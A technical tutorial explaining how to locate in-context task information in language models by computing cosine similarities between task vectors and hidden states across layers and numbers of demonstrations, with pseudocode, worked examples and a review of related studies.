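# Locating in-context task information by cosine similarity between task vectors and hidden states

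## Task vectors, hidden states and what "stored" can mean

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given "France → Paris, Australia → Canberra, Peru →", a capable model continues with "Lima" without being told that the task is to name capitals. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) gives nearly the same definition and credits a 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues. Each input-output pair in the prompt is a demonstration, or shot, and k is the number of them (two here). "Peru" is the query. The arrow is the separator token, and the last arrow matters most because the model predicts the answer there.

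Before it outputs "Lima", the model has to infer the rule from the demonstrations (capital, not largest city, which Canberra rules out). In 2023 researchers found that a single internal vector, copied from the model while it processes such a prompt, can often replace the demonstrations. They called it a task vector. One can then compute the cosine similarity between the task vector and the model's hidden state at every layer, repeat this for different values of k, and look for high values. The resulting grid looks like a map of where the model stores the task. How far it can be read that way depends on what the hidden states contain, what cosine similarity measures, and what "stored" means.

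### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In LLaMA 7B, one of the models in the 2023 experiment, the vectors have 4,096 coordinates and there are 32 layers. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 hidden states in that model.

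Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from other positions, then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. In these models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The last arrow comes after the query and all the demonstrations, so its hidden states can depend on all of them.

A layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. In the notation of McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, the state after layer ℓ is

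$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ stands for the layer's attention and feed-forward parts and Norm rescales the input to a standard size. Written out from the bottom of the stack, $h_\ell$ is the token's starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it.

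Finding the task at layer 15 doesn't mean that layer 15 computed anything about it. If layer 10 wrote the task into the residual stream and nothing removed it, it will also be detectable at layers 11, 12 and 15. The stream at the last arrow also carries other information, such as the country named in the query, the format of the prompt and, in later layers, the upcoming answer.

Some newer architectures do not combine layer outputs by a plain sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reviews two of them: Attention Residuals, in which each block takes a learned weighted mix of earlier outputs, and Hyper-Connections, which carry several parallel streams per token. Anyone measuring "the hidden state at layer ℓ" in either kind of model first has to specify which vector they mean.

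### Cosine similarity

For a task vector θ and a hidden state h, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\theta, h) = \frac{\theta \cdot h}{\lVert\theta\rVert \, \lVert h\rVert},$$

the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) works through a small case. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have cosine 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Multiply the second by five and the cosine is still 0.8.

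Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. This mostly helps when comparing layers, because hidden states get longer with depth and a raw dot product would tend to rise for that reason alone. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. McClendon and colleagues also point out that each layer normalises its input before using it, so the forward computation depends far more on a hidden state's direction than on its scale.

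A task vector's length can still matter, because it can vary with the task information being studied. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* that task vectors in Google's Gemma 3 models tend to get shorter as the prompt gains demonstrations, while in some Qwen3 models they tend to get longer. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can't detect either trend.

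### The experiment of Hendel, Geva and Globerson

The idea of a task vector in this sense comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. (They borrowed the term from work on directions in a model's weights, which are a different object. Other researchers build similar vectors from the outputs of attention heads, usually under the name function vectors.) Their hypothesis was that in-context learning splits into two stages. If S is the set of demonstrations, x the query and T the whole transformer, then

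$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S)).$$

The first part, $\mathcal{A}$, compresses the demonstrations into a vector θ without using the query. The second part, f, applies θ to the query without going back to the demonstrations. Under this proposal, the model forms θ at the last arrow in the layers up to some layer L, then uses it in the later layers.

An ordinary run of the model can't test this. The early layers at the last arrow can attend to the query, so θ might contain information about it, and the later layers can attend to the demonstrations, so f might not need θ. To keep the real query out of θ, Hendel and colleagues ran the demonstrations with an unrelated dummy query and copied the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. They also tried blocking attention to the query, but this worked poorly. To keep f from using the demonstrations, they ran the model on only the real query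 and an arrow, replaced the arrow's hidden state at layer L with the copied one, and let the model finish its computation.

This overwriting is an instance of activation patching, in which researchers replace a hidden state in one run with one from another run and observe how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying a state from the first run into the second changes "Rome" to "Paris", that state was sufficient, in that context, to produce the first run's behaviour. What a patch tests depends on the direction of the copying. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish patches that restore a behaviour, which test whether a state is sufficient for it, from patches that break one, which test whether the state is necessary. Neither result implies the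 other. The task-vector patch restores a behaviour, so it tests sufficiency.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers, in four groups: algorithmic (next letter, first item of a list), translation, linguistic (plurals, tenses, antonyms) and factual (such as country to capital). The models were LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. Each task was run under three conditions: a normal prompt containing demonstrations, the query alone, and the query alone with θ patched in. Patching kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of the normal prompt, while the query alone reached only 10 to 20%.

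The averages hide a fair amount of spread, as some of the figures for LLaMA 13B show:

| Task | Query alone | Query with θ patched in | Normal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For capitals and past tenses, the model scores almost as well with the vector as with demonstrations. For French to English, the vector recovers a bit more than half of the gap between the scores with and without demonstrations. The list task is weak evidence either way, because the model mostly picks the first item even without help (LLaMA 30B does so 96% of the time). The worst cases are in the smaller models. On English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B scored 0.76 with demonstrations and 0.26 with the vector.

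The choice of L matters a lot for how later work should use this result. Hendel and colleagues patched at different layers, measured accuracy on a development set and kept the layer with the highest accuracy. In every model, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer, despite large differences in size and depth. They didn't use cosine similarity to choose L, so the experiment doesn't show how cosine similarity varies with depth or whether it peaks at the same layer. The two measures could plausibly peak at different layers. For instance, a state copied from near the top of the stack may already contain the answer to the dummy query, which would ruin the patch however much task information the state still held.

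A further experiment tested whether the model relies on θ when demonstrations are also available. The prompt demonstrated one task while the patch supplied the vector for a conflicting one. With "next letter" demonstrations and the "to uppercase" vector, the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. It followed the vector 78% of the time with "last item" demonstrations and the "first item" vector, and 95% of the time with past-tense demonstrations and the gerund vector. Without interference, accuracy on the demonstrated tasks was 92%, 95% and 96%, respectively. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but the model mostly followed the vector. This is better evidence about whether the model uses θ than the main result, because the model could have used the demonstrations instead, though it covers only three pairs of tasks.

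Using LLaMA 7B, Hendel and colleagues made 50 task vectors for each task from different demonstrations and dummy queries, and found that vectors of the same task lie closer together than vectors of different tasks. Comparing hidden states with a task vector depends on something like this, since otherwise each prompt would yield its own unrelated vector. They also applied the model's output layer directly to θ to see which tokens it ranks highest, a method called the logit lens. For French to English in LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens include "English" and "translate". In Pythia 12B, the same task gives "in", "and", "m" and other fragments, yet patching that model's vector raised accuracy from 0.14 to 0.68, so a task vector can work even when the logit lens doesn't reveal the task.

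The authors acknowledge that their tasks are simple, that the answers are one token long, and that they do not explain how the model forms θ or how the later layers apply it. Li and colleagues later repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and again generally found that the middle layers worked best.

### Three claims behind one word

The claim that a model stores the task at layer L might mean that an observer can read the task from the hidden state there, that the hidden state points along the task vector, or that the model uses the hidden state to produce its answer. People easily confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

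Readability is the weakest of the three. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from hidden states which task the prompt demonstrates. If it succeeds on prompts it wasn't trained on, the information is present. Philosophers and neuroscientists have long wanted more than this before calling something a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the concepts in circulation into states that carry information, states that carry it in a form the rest of the system could use, and states that the system does use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed for natural language processing in 2023. Two of them draw a similar line: the activations bear information about a property, and the system uses that information to perform the task. (The third concerns misrepresentation.)

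Experiments on in-context tasks also show a gap between the information present in hidden states and the information the model uses. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states at the formatting tokens of question-and-answer prompts, and at every one of these tokens the probes identified which of 14 tasks was under way almost perfectly. The researchers then patched the states into the matching positions of prompts without demonstrations. Patching the colon just before the answer restored the task, but patching the "Q", the colon after it, the "A" or the line break restored almost nothing on most tasks. A probe alone would therefore have located the task nearly everywhere in the prompt. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may explain part of the probes' success, though accuracy stayed high on a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary. States from some of the other tokens also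 had partial effects when the researchers moved them to the answer colon, so the division between tokens isn't perfectly clean.

A hidden state can also affect a model's output even when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, patching some middle-layer states flips the model's answer, although probes recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes at the same positions are highly accurate, but patching those positions has no effect.

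Claims about use therefore need an intervention, but even a successful one is limited evidence. The state at layer L already reflects the computation of all the layers below, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, so a patch that restores the task at L shows that enough information has arrived by then, not that layer L put it there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that an effect on behaviour establishes that a component matters, but not what it does.

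Of the three claims, a cosine directly measures only the one about direction, which is how closely the hidden state at this layer points along this particular task vector. A low cosine doesn't rule out readability. Suppose the task vector is (1, 0, 0), and at some other layer the capital task gives the state (0, 1, 1) while a translation task gives (0, 1, −1). Both cosines are zero, but the sign of the third coordinate identifies the task. Early layers might well represent the task in a form like this, which later layers then convert.

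High values can be just as misleading. Suppose the task vector is (10, 1), where the first component is common to all prompts and the second represents the task. Its cosine similarity is 0.995 with (10, 0), a state with no task information, and 0.98 with (10, −1), the state for the opposite task.

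## Computing the similarity for every layer and number of examples

The similarity profile is a grid with one cosine similarity for each layer and each number of examples, k. A single value, such as 0.98 at layer 15, means little without values from the same model at layer 5, with fewer examples, or on a different task. Computing the profile takes a few thousand short runs of the model and some simple arithmetic. The main difficulty is choosing the prompts and the reference vector, which is the task vector to compare the hidden states with.

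### The procedure

A good starting point is about ten tasks in a single prompt format, such as "input → output" with a line break after each pair. If one task used arrows and another used colons, their hidden states at the separator would differ for reasons unrelated to the task. It also helps if several tasks take the same kind of input. English to French, English to Spanish and antonyms all start from English words, so the inputs don't reveal which of the three tasks is being done.

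The model should also be able to do the tasks, or there may be no task vector to find. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on every candidate task with 20-demonstration prompts before picking three for close study. The model got 97% of past tenses right, 72% of English-to-French translations and 60% of antonyms.

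The next step is to split each task's word pairs into two pools, one for building the reference vector and one for the measurement. Reusing prompts would inflate the similarity, because the reference would include the states it is compared with. Even if all the hidden states were perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between one state and an average of n states that includes it would be 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 prompts, 0.32 for 10, and 1 for a single prompt. Yan and colleagues drew their reference prompts from 200 word pairs and kept the evaluation queries separate. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) builds its vectors from prompts with 10 demonstrations, tests on 50 new prompts with different queries, and runs the whole procedure five times. Repeating the procedure is worthwhile because it shows how much a result depends on the particular reference.

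The rest of the computation is a pair of loops, shown below for a 32-layer model. L is the layer where patching works best, found beforehand on other prompts.

```
for each task t:
    split the word pairs of t into pools A[t] and B[t]
    for i = 1 to 100:
        prompt = 16 demonstrations and a query, all from A[t]
        S[i] = hidden states at the last separator, layers 0 to 32
    ref[t] = average of S[1] to S[100]      # one vector per layer

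for each task t:
    for i = 1 to 50:
        draw a query and an ordered list of 16 demonstrations from B[t]
        for k in 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16:
            prompt = first k demonstrations, then the query
            H = hidden states at the last separator, layers 0 to 32
            for each task r and each layer l:
                fixed[t, r, k, l, i] = cos(ref[r][L], H[l])
                same[t, r, k, l, i]  = cos(ref[r][l], H[l])

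for each t, r, k and l:
    average fixed and same over i
    resample the 50 prompts to get a 95% interval
```

The query stays the same as k grows, and each longer prompt contains all the demonstrations of the shorter ones. A difference between k = 4 and k = 8 therefore can't come from a change of query. The loop over r compares every state with the references of all ten tasks, because the similarity to the other tasks serves as a baseline. (The number of demonstrations behind the reference, here 16, also affects the shape of the curve across k.)

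Layer 0 is the arrow token's embedding, before any layer has run. In models that handle position inside attention, such as Llama and Qwen, this vector is identical for every prompt. At layer 0, `same` is therefore exactly 1 for every task and every k, including k = 0. This is a useful check on the code and also shows that a cosine of 1 doesn't require any task information.

Papers number layers differently, so the same number can refer to different layers. Li and colleagues count the layers from 0, so their layer 2 is the third layer. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues number the embedding 0, so their layer 2 is the second layer. Some software libraries apply the model's final normalisation to the last hidden state they return, which can change its direction.

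A suitable plot has layers on the horizontal axis and one curve per k, with its interval. A heat map of layers against k is more compact but has no room for the intervals. The intervals in the pseudocode only cover variation between prompts. All 50 prompts of a task share one reference, so an unlucky reference would shift the whole curve without widening its interval. An average over tasks needs an interval computed by resampling the tasks, and with only ten tasks that interval will be wide. Showing each task's curve separately is often more informative.

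The measurement takes little compute. Running 50 prompts for each of ten tasks at each of six values of k takes 3,000 runs, and building the references takes another 1,000. A 32-layer model gives 33 states per run, counting the embedding, so the measurement produces 99,000 states. Each state has 4,096 coordinates of two bytes each, so storing them all takes about 0.8 gigabytes. Comparing each state with ten references from its own layer requires 990,000 cosines, which take negligible compute next to running the model.

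Even 500 measurement runs could be enough. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the hidden state at the arrow inside the fifth demonstration of a 16-demonstration prompt depends only on four complete demonstrations and one input. It is the same hidden state that a four-demonstration prompt would give with that input as the query, so a single long run supplies every value of k. However, the query then changes with k, which adds noise to the comparison that the nested prompts were meant to keep clean.

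### Averaging the cosines

The pseudocode computes a cosine for each prompt and then averages the cosines. Averaging the 50 hidden states first and then computing a single cosine can give a very different result. For example, the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with the task vector (1, 0), so the average cosine is 0.71. But the average of the two states is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the task vector.

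More generally, let $\hat\theta$ be the task vector scaled to length 1, and let $\bar u$ be the average of the hidden states after scaling each of them to length 1. Then

$$\text{average of cosines} = \hat\theta \cdot \bar u, \qquad \text{cosine of the average} = \frac{\hat\theta \cdot \bar u}{\lVert \bar u \rVert},$$

where the second formula assumes that the original states were equally long. The length of $\bar u$ is at most 1, and it shrinks as the states spread out in different directions. So the cosine of the average is always at least as large in absolute value, and the gap is widest when the prompts disagree most. Suppose each state consists of a part along the task vector and an equally long part that is peculiar to the prompt, with these peculiar parts all perpendicular to each other. Every single prompt has a cosine of 0.71. The average of 50 states has a cosine of 0.99, although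 no prompt put the model in a state like that.

Dividing by $\lVert \bar u \rVert$ could also distort the curve across k. Li and colleagues found that, in Gemma 3 models, task vectors from different prompts generally vary less as the number of demonstrations grows. If their directions also spread less, $\lVert \bar u \rVert$ rises with k, and dividing by it removes part of the increase that the profile is supposed to show.

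A cosine of averages is fine for comparing tasks with each other. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) averages layer 12 states over 50 prompts for each of four tasks and reports cosines of 0.65 to 0.75 between different tasks. These cosines measure how close the tasks' typical states are, and the similarity between individual prompts is probably lower.

### Which vector to use as the reference

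**An averaged hidden state.** The simplest reference is the vector from the 2023 patching experiment, the hidden state at the last arrow. Hendel and colleagues took it from a single prompt with a dummy query. Later researchers usually average over many prompts, which cancels much of what is specific to one query or one set of demonstrations. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, averaged over 100 prompts of 60 examples each and did so separately at every layer. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, averaged states at arrow tokens in layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B. (If such an average includes every arrow in the prompt, it mixes states that follow different numbers of demonstrations, which is undesirable when k is one of the axes.)

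The main reason to use this reference is that patching has shown it to work. It is also the same kind of object as the states being measured, so the cosine can get close to 1. Yan and colleagues compared it with several alternatives in a small transformer that they trained on sequences from three Markov chains, random processes in which the next token depends only on the current one. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating classes, gave task vectors whose cosine with the averaged ones was at least 0.94.

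They also measured how precise the vectors need to be. They set the task part of the hidden states to a chosen mixture of the three tasks and measured the distance (KL divergence) between the model's predictions and the predictions for that mixture. The distance was 0.233 without the intervention and 0.062 with the averaged vectors. It rose only to 0.075 when they rotated the vectors by 30 degrees (a cosine of 0.87 with the originals), and to 0.112 at 60 degrees. This is a toy model, but the results suggest that a moderately noisy average is good enough and that small differences in cosine may not matter much for behaviour.

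The averaged state has a serious weakness as a reference because averaging keeps everything all prompts share, including the format and the arrow. It also isn't quite a typical hidden state. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to break averaged vectors down with sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a combination of a few interpretable components. The result contained many components irrelevant to the task, and they argue this is partly because the vector pools information from many different states.

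**Difference between few-shot and zero-shot states.** One can subtract the average state at the last arrow without demonstrations from the average state with them. If both averages use the same queries, the subtraction cancels whatever the query and the arrow contribute equally to both. The difference contains everything the demonstrations changed, including the task but also effects that any demonstrations would have, such as a longer prompt and an established format.

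It makes sense to treat the measured states the same way, subtracting the average zero-shot state from each before taking the cosine. Subtracting each prompt's own zero-shot state instead would give the zero vector at k = 0, where the cosine is undefined.

Other difference vectors go by similar names. *In-context Vectors* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) runs the input and output of each example through the model separately, without any demonstrations, and subtracts the input's state from the output's. Its vector is the first principal component of these differences across examples, with one segment for each layer. This vector represents the change from input to output, such as from rude to polite text, and may bear little relation to the state at an arrow after several demonstrations. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so a cosine of −0.4 with this vector could equally be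 0.4 until someone fixes the orientation.

A task vector can also be a sum of attention-head outputs. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its output to the residual stream. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) averages these outputs at the final token over many few-shot prompts, selects the heads with a large causal effect on the answer, and sums their averages. One reason to use this sum is that information from the demonstrations can reach the last arrow only through the heads, while the sum leaves out the arrow's embedding and most of the other contents of the stream.

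For the same reason, a function vector's cosine similarity with a full hidden state may be low even when that state contains the whole vector. The name "task vector" doesn't show which kind of vector a paper uses, since Kharlapenko and colleagues use it for both the averaged states and the head-based vectors.

**A learned weighting of heads.** Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, object that a plain sum gives every selected head the same weight and ignores the rest. They keep all the heads and learn a weight for each. For task t, the vector at layer ℓ is

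$$v_\ell^t = \sum_j \omega_{\ell,j}\, \bar a_{\ell,j},$$

where $\bar a_{\ell,j}$ is the average output of head j in that layer and $\omega_{\ell,j}$ is its weight. To learn the weights, they shuffle the answers in the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer shows the task. They add the vectors to the model's layers and adjust the weights by gradient descent until the correct answer becomes more likely. The model itself doesn't change. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, this means learning 448 numbers.

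The method removes the need to pick heads or layers by hand, and the training ties the vectors directly to the model's output. However, this training can make the vectors less suitable for measuring similarity. Gradient descent finds a direction that produces the right answer when added, but the model's own hidden states may not point in that direction during ordinary in-context learning. Each $v_\ell^t$ is also built only from heads in layer ℓ, so it resembles what that layer adds, whereas the hidden state also contains the contributions of all earlier layers.

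A small calculation shows how much the choice matters. Let the average state at the last arrow be (10, 1) with 16 demonstrations, the task vector of the earlier example, and (10, 0) without any. The difference reference is then (0, 1). Comparing the unmodified hidden states with each reference gives:

| Reference | Cosine at k = 0 | Cosine at k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged state (10, 1) | 0.995 | 1.00 |
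| Difference (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Both rows describe the same change in the same model, but a reader who saw only one might conclude that the task was there all along (from the first row) or that it barely appears (from the second). The two references have a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with each other.

A similar-looking result from a real model is less informative than it seems. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models a random walk over a hidden grid of fruit names, followed by example pairs showing a move of two steps to the right. The model had to make the same move from a new fruit. Each demonstration was a complete puzzle of this kind with its own arrangement of fruits. The researchers defined a "shot vector" as the average few-shot state minus the average zero-shot state. In Qwen3-4B-Base,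 they found it nearly orthogonal to the task vector of Hendel and colleagues on all five grid shapes they tried.

But Matsutani and colleagues took the shot vector at the fruit names in the final puzzle's random walk and the task vector at the line break just before the answer. The shot vector is also a difference, while the task vector is a raw state, so the comparison changes both the token and whether anything is subtracted. Unrelated vectors would also be nearly orthogonal, since two random vectors in the model's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of around ±0.02. The result does show that a shot vector can't replace a task vector. Isolating the effect of the subtraction would require taking both vectors at the line break.

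The averaged state seems like the best default for most profiles, as long as the analysis also removes what all prompts share. It has the clearest link to the patching results and requires the fewest extra decisions. The head-based vectors are more useful for checking whether a pattern holds with a different reference.

### One fixed reference or a new one at each layer

The arrays `fixed` and `same` in the pseudocode differ by a single index. The fixed reference is the task vector from layer L, which is compared with the hidden states at every layer. The same-layer reference is a new task vector at each layer, which is compared only with the hidden states from that layer. Both cosines can always be computed because all layers of an ordinary transformer have the same width.

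A fixed reference and a same-layer reference can give completely different results. In the earlier example, the fixed task vector (1, 0, 0) had a cosine of 0 with the states at another layer for both capitals, (0, 1, 1), and translation, (0, 1, −1). With (0, 1, 1) as a same-layer reference, capitals score 1 and translation scores 0, so the task is clearly visible. However, the same-layer profile for capitals would be 1 at both layers, which doesn't show that the model represents the task differently at each.

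A fixed reference suits finding where else in the model the vector that works at layer L appears. Its similarity profile tends to peak near L by construction, since neighbouring layers share most of their running sum. A same-layer reference suits finding the layer and the number of demonstrations from which a prompt resembles other prompts of its task. It has no built-in peak at one layer, but high values at layers 5 and 15 don't show that the same vector is present at both.

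The type of reference vector can determine whether to compare every layer with one fixed reference or each layer with its own. A function vector in the style of Todd and colleagues is a fixed reference because it sums the outputs of heads from several layers. The methods of Saglam and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues give a vector for each layer. Averaged states allow both comparisons. Comparing the reference from each of the 33 layers with the states at each of the 33 layers gives a table of 1,089 cosines per prompt and task. The diagonal is the same-layer profile, and each row is the profile for a fixed reference from a different layer L. The table needs no further runs of the model and shows whether the peak moves when L changes.

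### Published measurements of this kind

Searches found no published plot of exactly this kind, with a fixed task vector, all layers and several values of k, but they did find several similar ones.

The earliest study, *Decoding In-Context Learning* (2023), uses cosine similarity but no task vector. It compares prompts that describe points on a line to see whether those with the same slope have similar representations. The match between slope and representation improved with more examples at the middle layer and at four of five other layers (all but the first). Each prompt's representation pools the states of all its tokens, so we can't infer from this result what happens at the last separator.

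*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) covers layers and numbers of examples together, in a three-layer transformer trained on linear regression. It shows two-dimensional projections of the hidden states instead of cosine similarities. By the input to the third layer, the states had begun to cluster by task, but the clusters overlapped considerably.

Li and colleagues come closest to covering every combination of layer and number of examples, but they measured patching accuracy rather than similarity. They patched at every third layer of the smaller Gemma 3 models and every sixth layer of the largest, using eight demonstrations (k = 8). For some tasks they repeated the search with other numbers of demonstrations and got very similar results overall. They then used the layer chosen at k = 8 for all values of k from 0 to 32. A similarity profile for the same models could be compared directly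 with these results.

Yan and colleagues used the most similar method, with same-layer references in 12 pretrained models and 12 word tasks. They measured every layer at 20 demonstrations. Their score, R², is the share of a hidden state's squared distance from the overall average state that a combination of the task vectors accounts for. With a single task vector, R² would be roughly the square of the cosine taken after subtracting the average state, so an R² of 0.55 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.74. With all 12 vectors, R² measures how well they jointly account for the hidden state, so the cosine with the correct task's vector may well be lower.

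In every model, R² rose through the early layers, peaked between 41% and 71% of the way up, and fell towards the output. Some of the results, with the median accuracy over the 12 tasks:

| Model | Layers | Layer of the peak | R² at the peak | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 22 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 18 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
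| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

Gemma-3-4B had the highest peak, 0.70, but ordinary prose with no task in it already scored 0.38 there.

Yan and colleagues varied the number of examples but show results at only one selected layer per model. They expressed each hidden state as a combination of five task vectors and checked whether the largest coefficient belonged to the right task. After one example, it did 18 to 32% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. After four, it did at least 97% of the time in every model.

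A related experiment shows how much the choice of score can matter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read statements by someone with a particular personality, which served as the task. For one of the three personalities, the coefficient on the correct vector rose from 0.33, its starting value by construction, to 0.60 after 16 statements. But R² was only 0.16, so the task vectors explained little of the hidden state. After 128 statements, the coefficient was 0.95 and R² was 0.72.

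Such scores may not be a reliable measure of ability. The two Llama models in the table have about the same R² as Mistral, yet they gave the right answer far less often. The answer scoring may be partly responsible, since it checks only the first token. Either way, recording the model's accuracy for each task and each k alongside the similarity is worthwhile and takes no extra runs.

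## Subtracting the similarity that any two prompts share

Two unrelated passages can have very similar hidden states. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three models and compared the hidden states at each prompt's last token. The average cosine similarity was about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, but only about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It changed little across layers, excluding the last.

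Suppose the hidden state for a prompt about capitals has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the task vector for capitals. In Llama, this could be good evidence that the state contains the task, but in Pythia, an unrelated passage might score as high. In both models, in-context prompts probably have a higher baseline similarity than Wikipedia text because they share a format and end in the same token. The useful measure is therefore the part of the similarity that depends on the task.

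### Where the shared similarity comes from

Hidden states tend to crowd around a few directions, a property called anisotropy. This raises the average cosine between them above zero, the value it would have if they pointed equally in all directions. Ethayarajh (2019) made an early measurement of this in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, using random words from different sentences. In GPT-2, their average cosine was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last of the 12 layers. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average from the similarities measured at that layer. For example, if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words are on average.

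Much of this similarity comes from an offset that the activations share. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes activations as displaced from the origin in a consistent direction, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures this offset. The second paper finds the centre by averaging the states of each token type and then averaging over all types. In GPT-2, the distance from the origin to the centre grows from 35 to 379 over the layers. The typical distance from a token type's average state to the centre is about 0.8 times the origin-to-centre distance in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the end.

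These ratios roughly predict the cosines. Two states have a cosine of 1/(1 + r²) if their deviations from the centre are perpendicular to the offset and to each other, where r is the length of each deviation relative to the offset. That gives 0.61 for r = 0.8 and 0.92 for r = 0.3, fairly close to the cosines Ethayarajh measured on individual words.

A few coordinates can also dominate the cosine. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, and Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed how much each one contributes in four models with 768 coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine between random tokens. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6%. Timkey and van Schijndel then set coordinates to zero one at a time and recorded how the predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the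 coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions.

Outlier dimensions may still have a function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds them in the last layer of many modern models and argues that they favour frequent tokens. Most of them are not outliers in earlier layers, so a list of dominant coordinates from one layer won't work for the others.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations in current Llama and Qwen models. These values often exceed the typical scale by several orders of magnitude, and they occur in a few coordinates, at a few tokens, and only in intermediate layers. In Qwen3 8B they appear at layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers. If the separator were one of the affected tokens, those coordinates would dominate its similarity profile through most of the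 model. Printing the largest coordinates at the separator would show whether it is affected.

The dominant directions may not contain the information of interest. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied how models represent text in ten languages. In Qwen3-8B, random pairs of hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and two directions accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer they examined most closely. Linear probes restricted to the high-variance directions identified the language no better than chance in a band of layers, whereas probes on the remaining directions were 96 to 99% accurate.

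Prompt format adds further similarity. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors (sums of attention-head outputs) for seven concepts, including antonyms and plurals, from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had a mean cosine of 0.90 across concepts, while vectors for the same concept from the two types were nearly orthogonal. Matched and mismatched prompts therefore need the same format.

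Format effects may be fairly easy to subtract. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares vectors for 1,036 concepts across prompt formats. Changing the format moved the vectors in largely the same way, and ten directions accounted for 71 to 75% of the movement.

### A worked example

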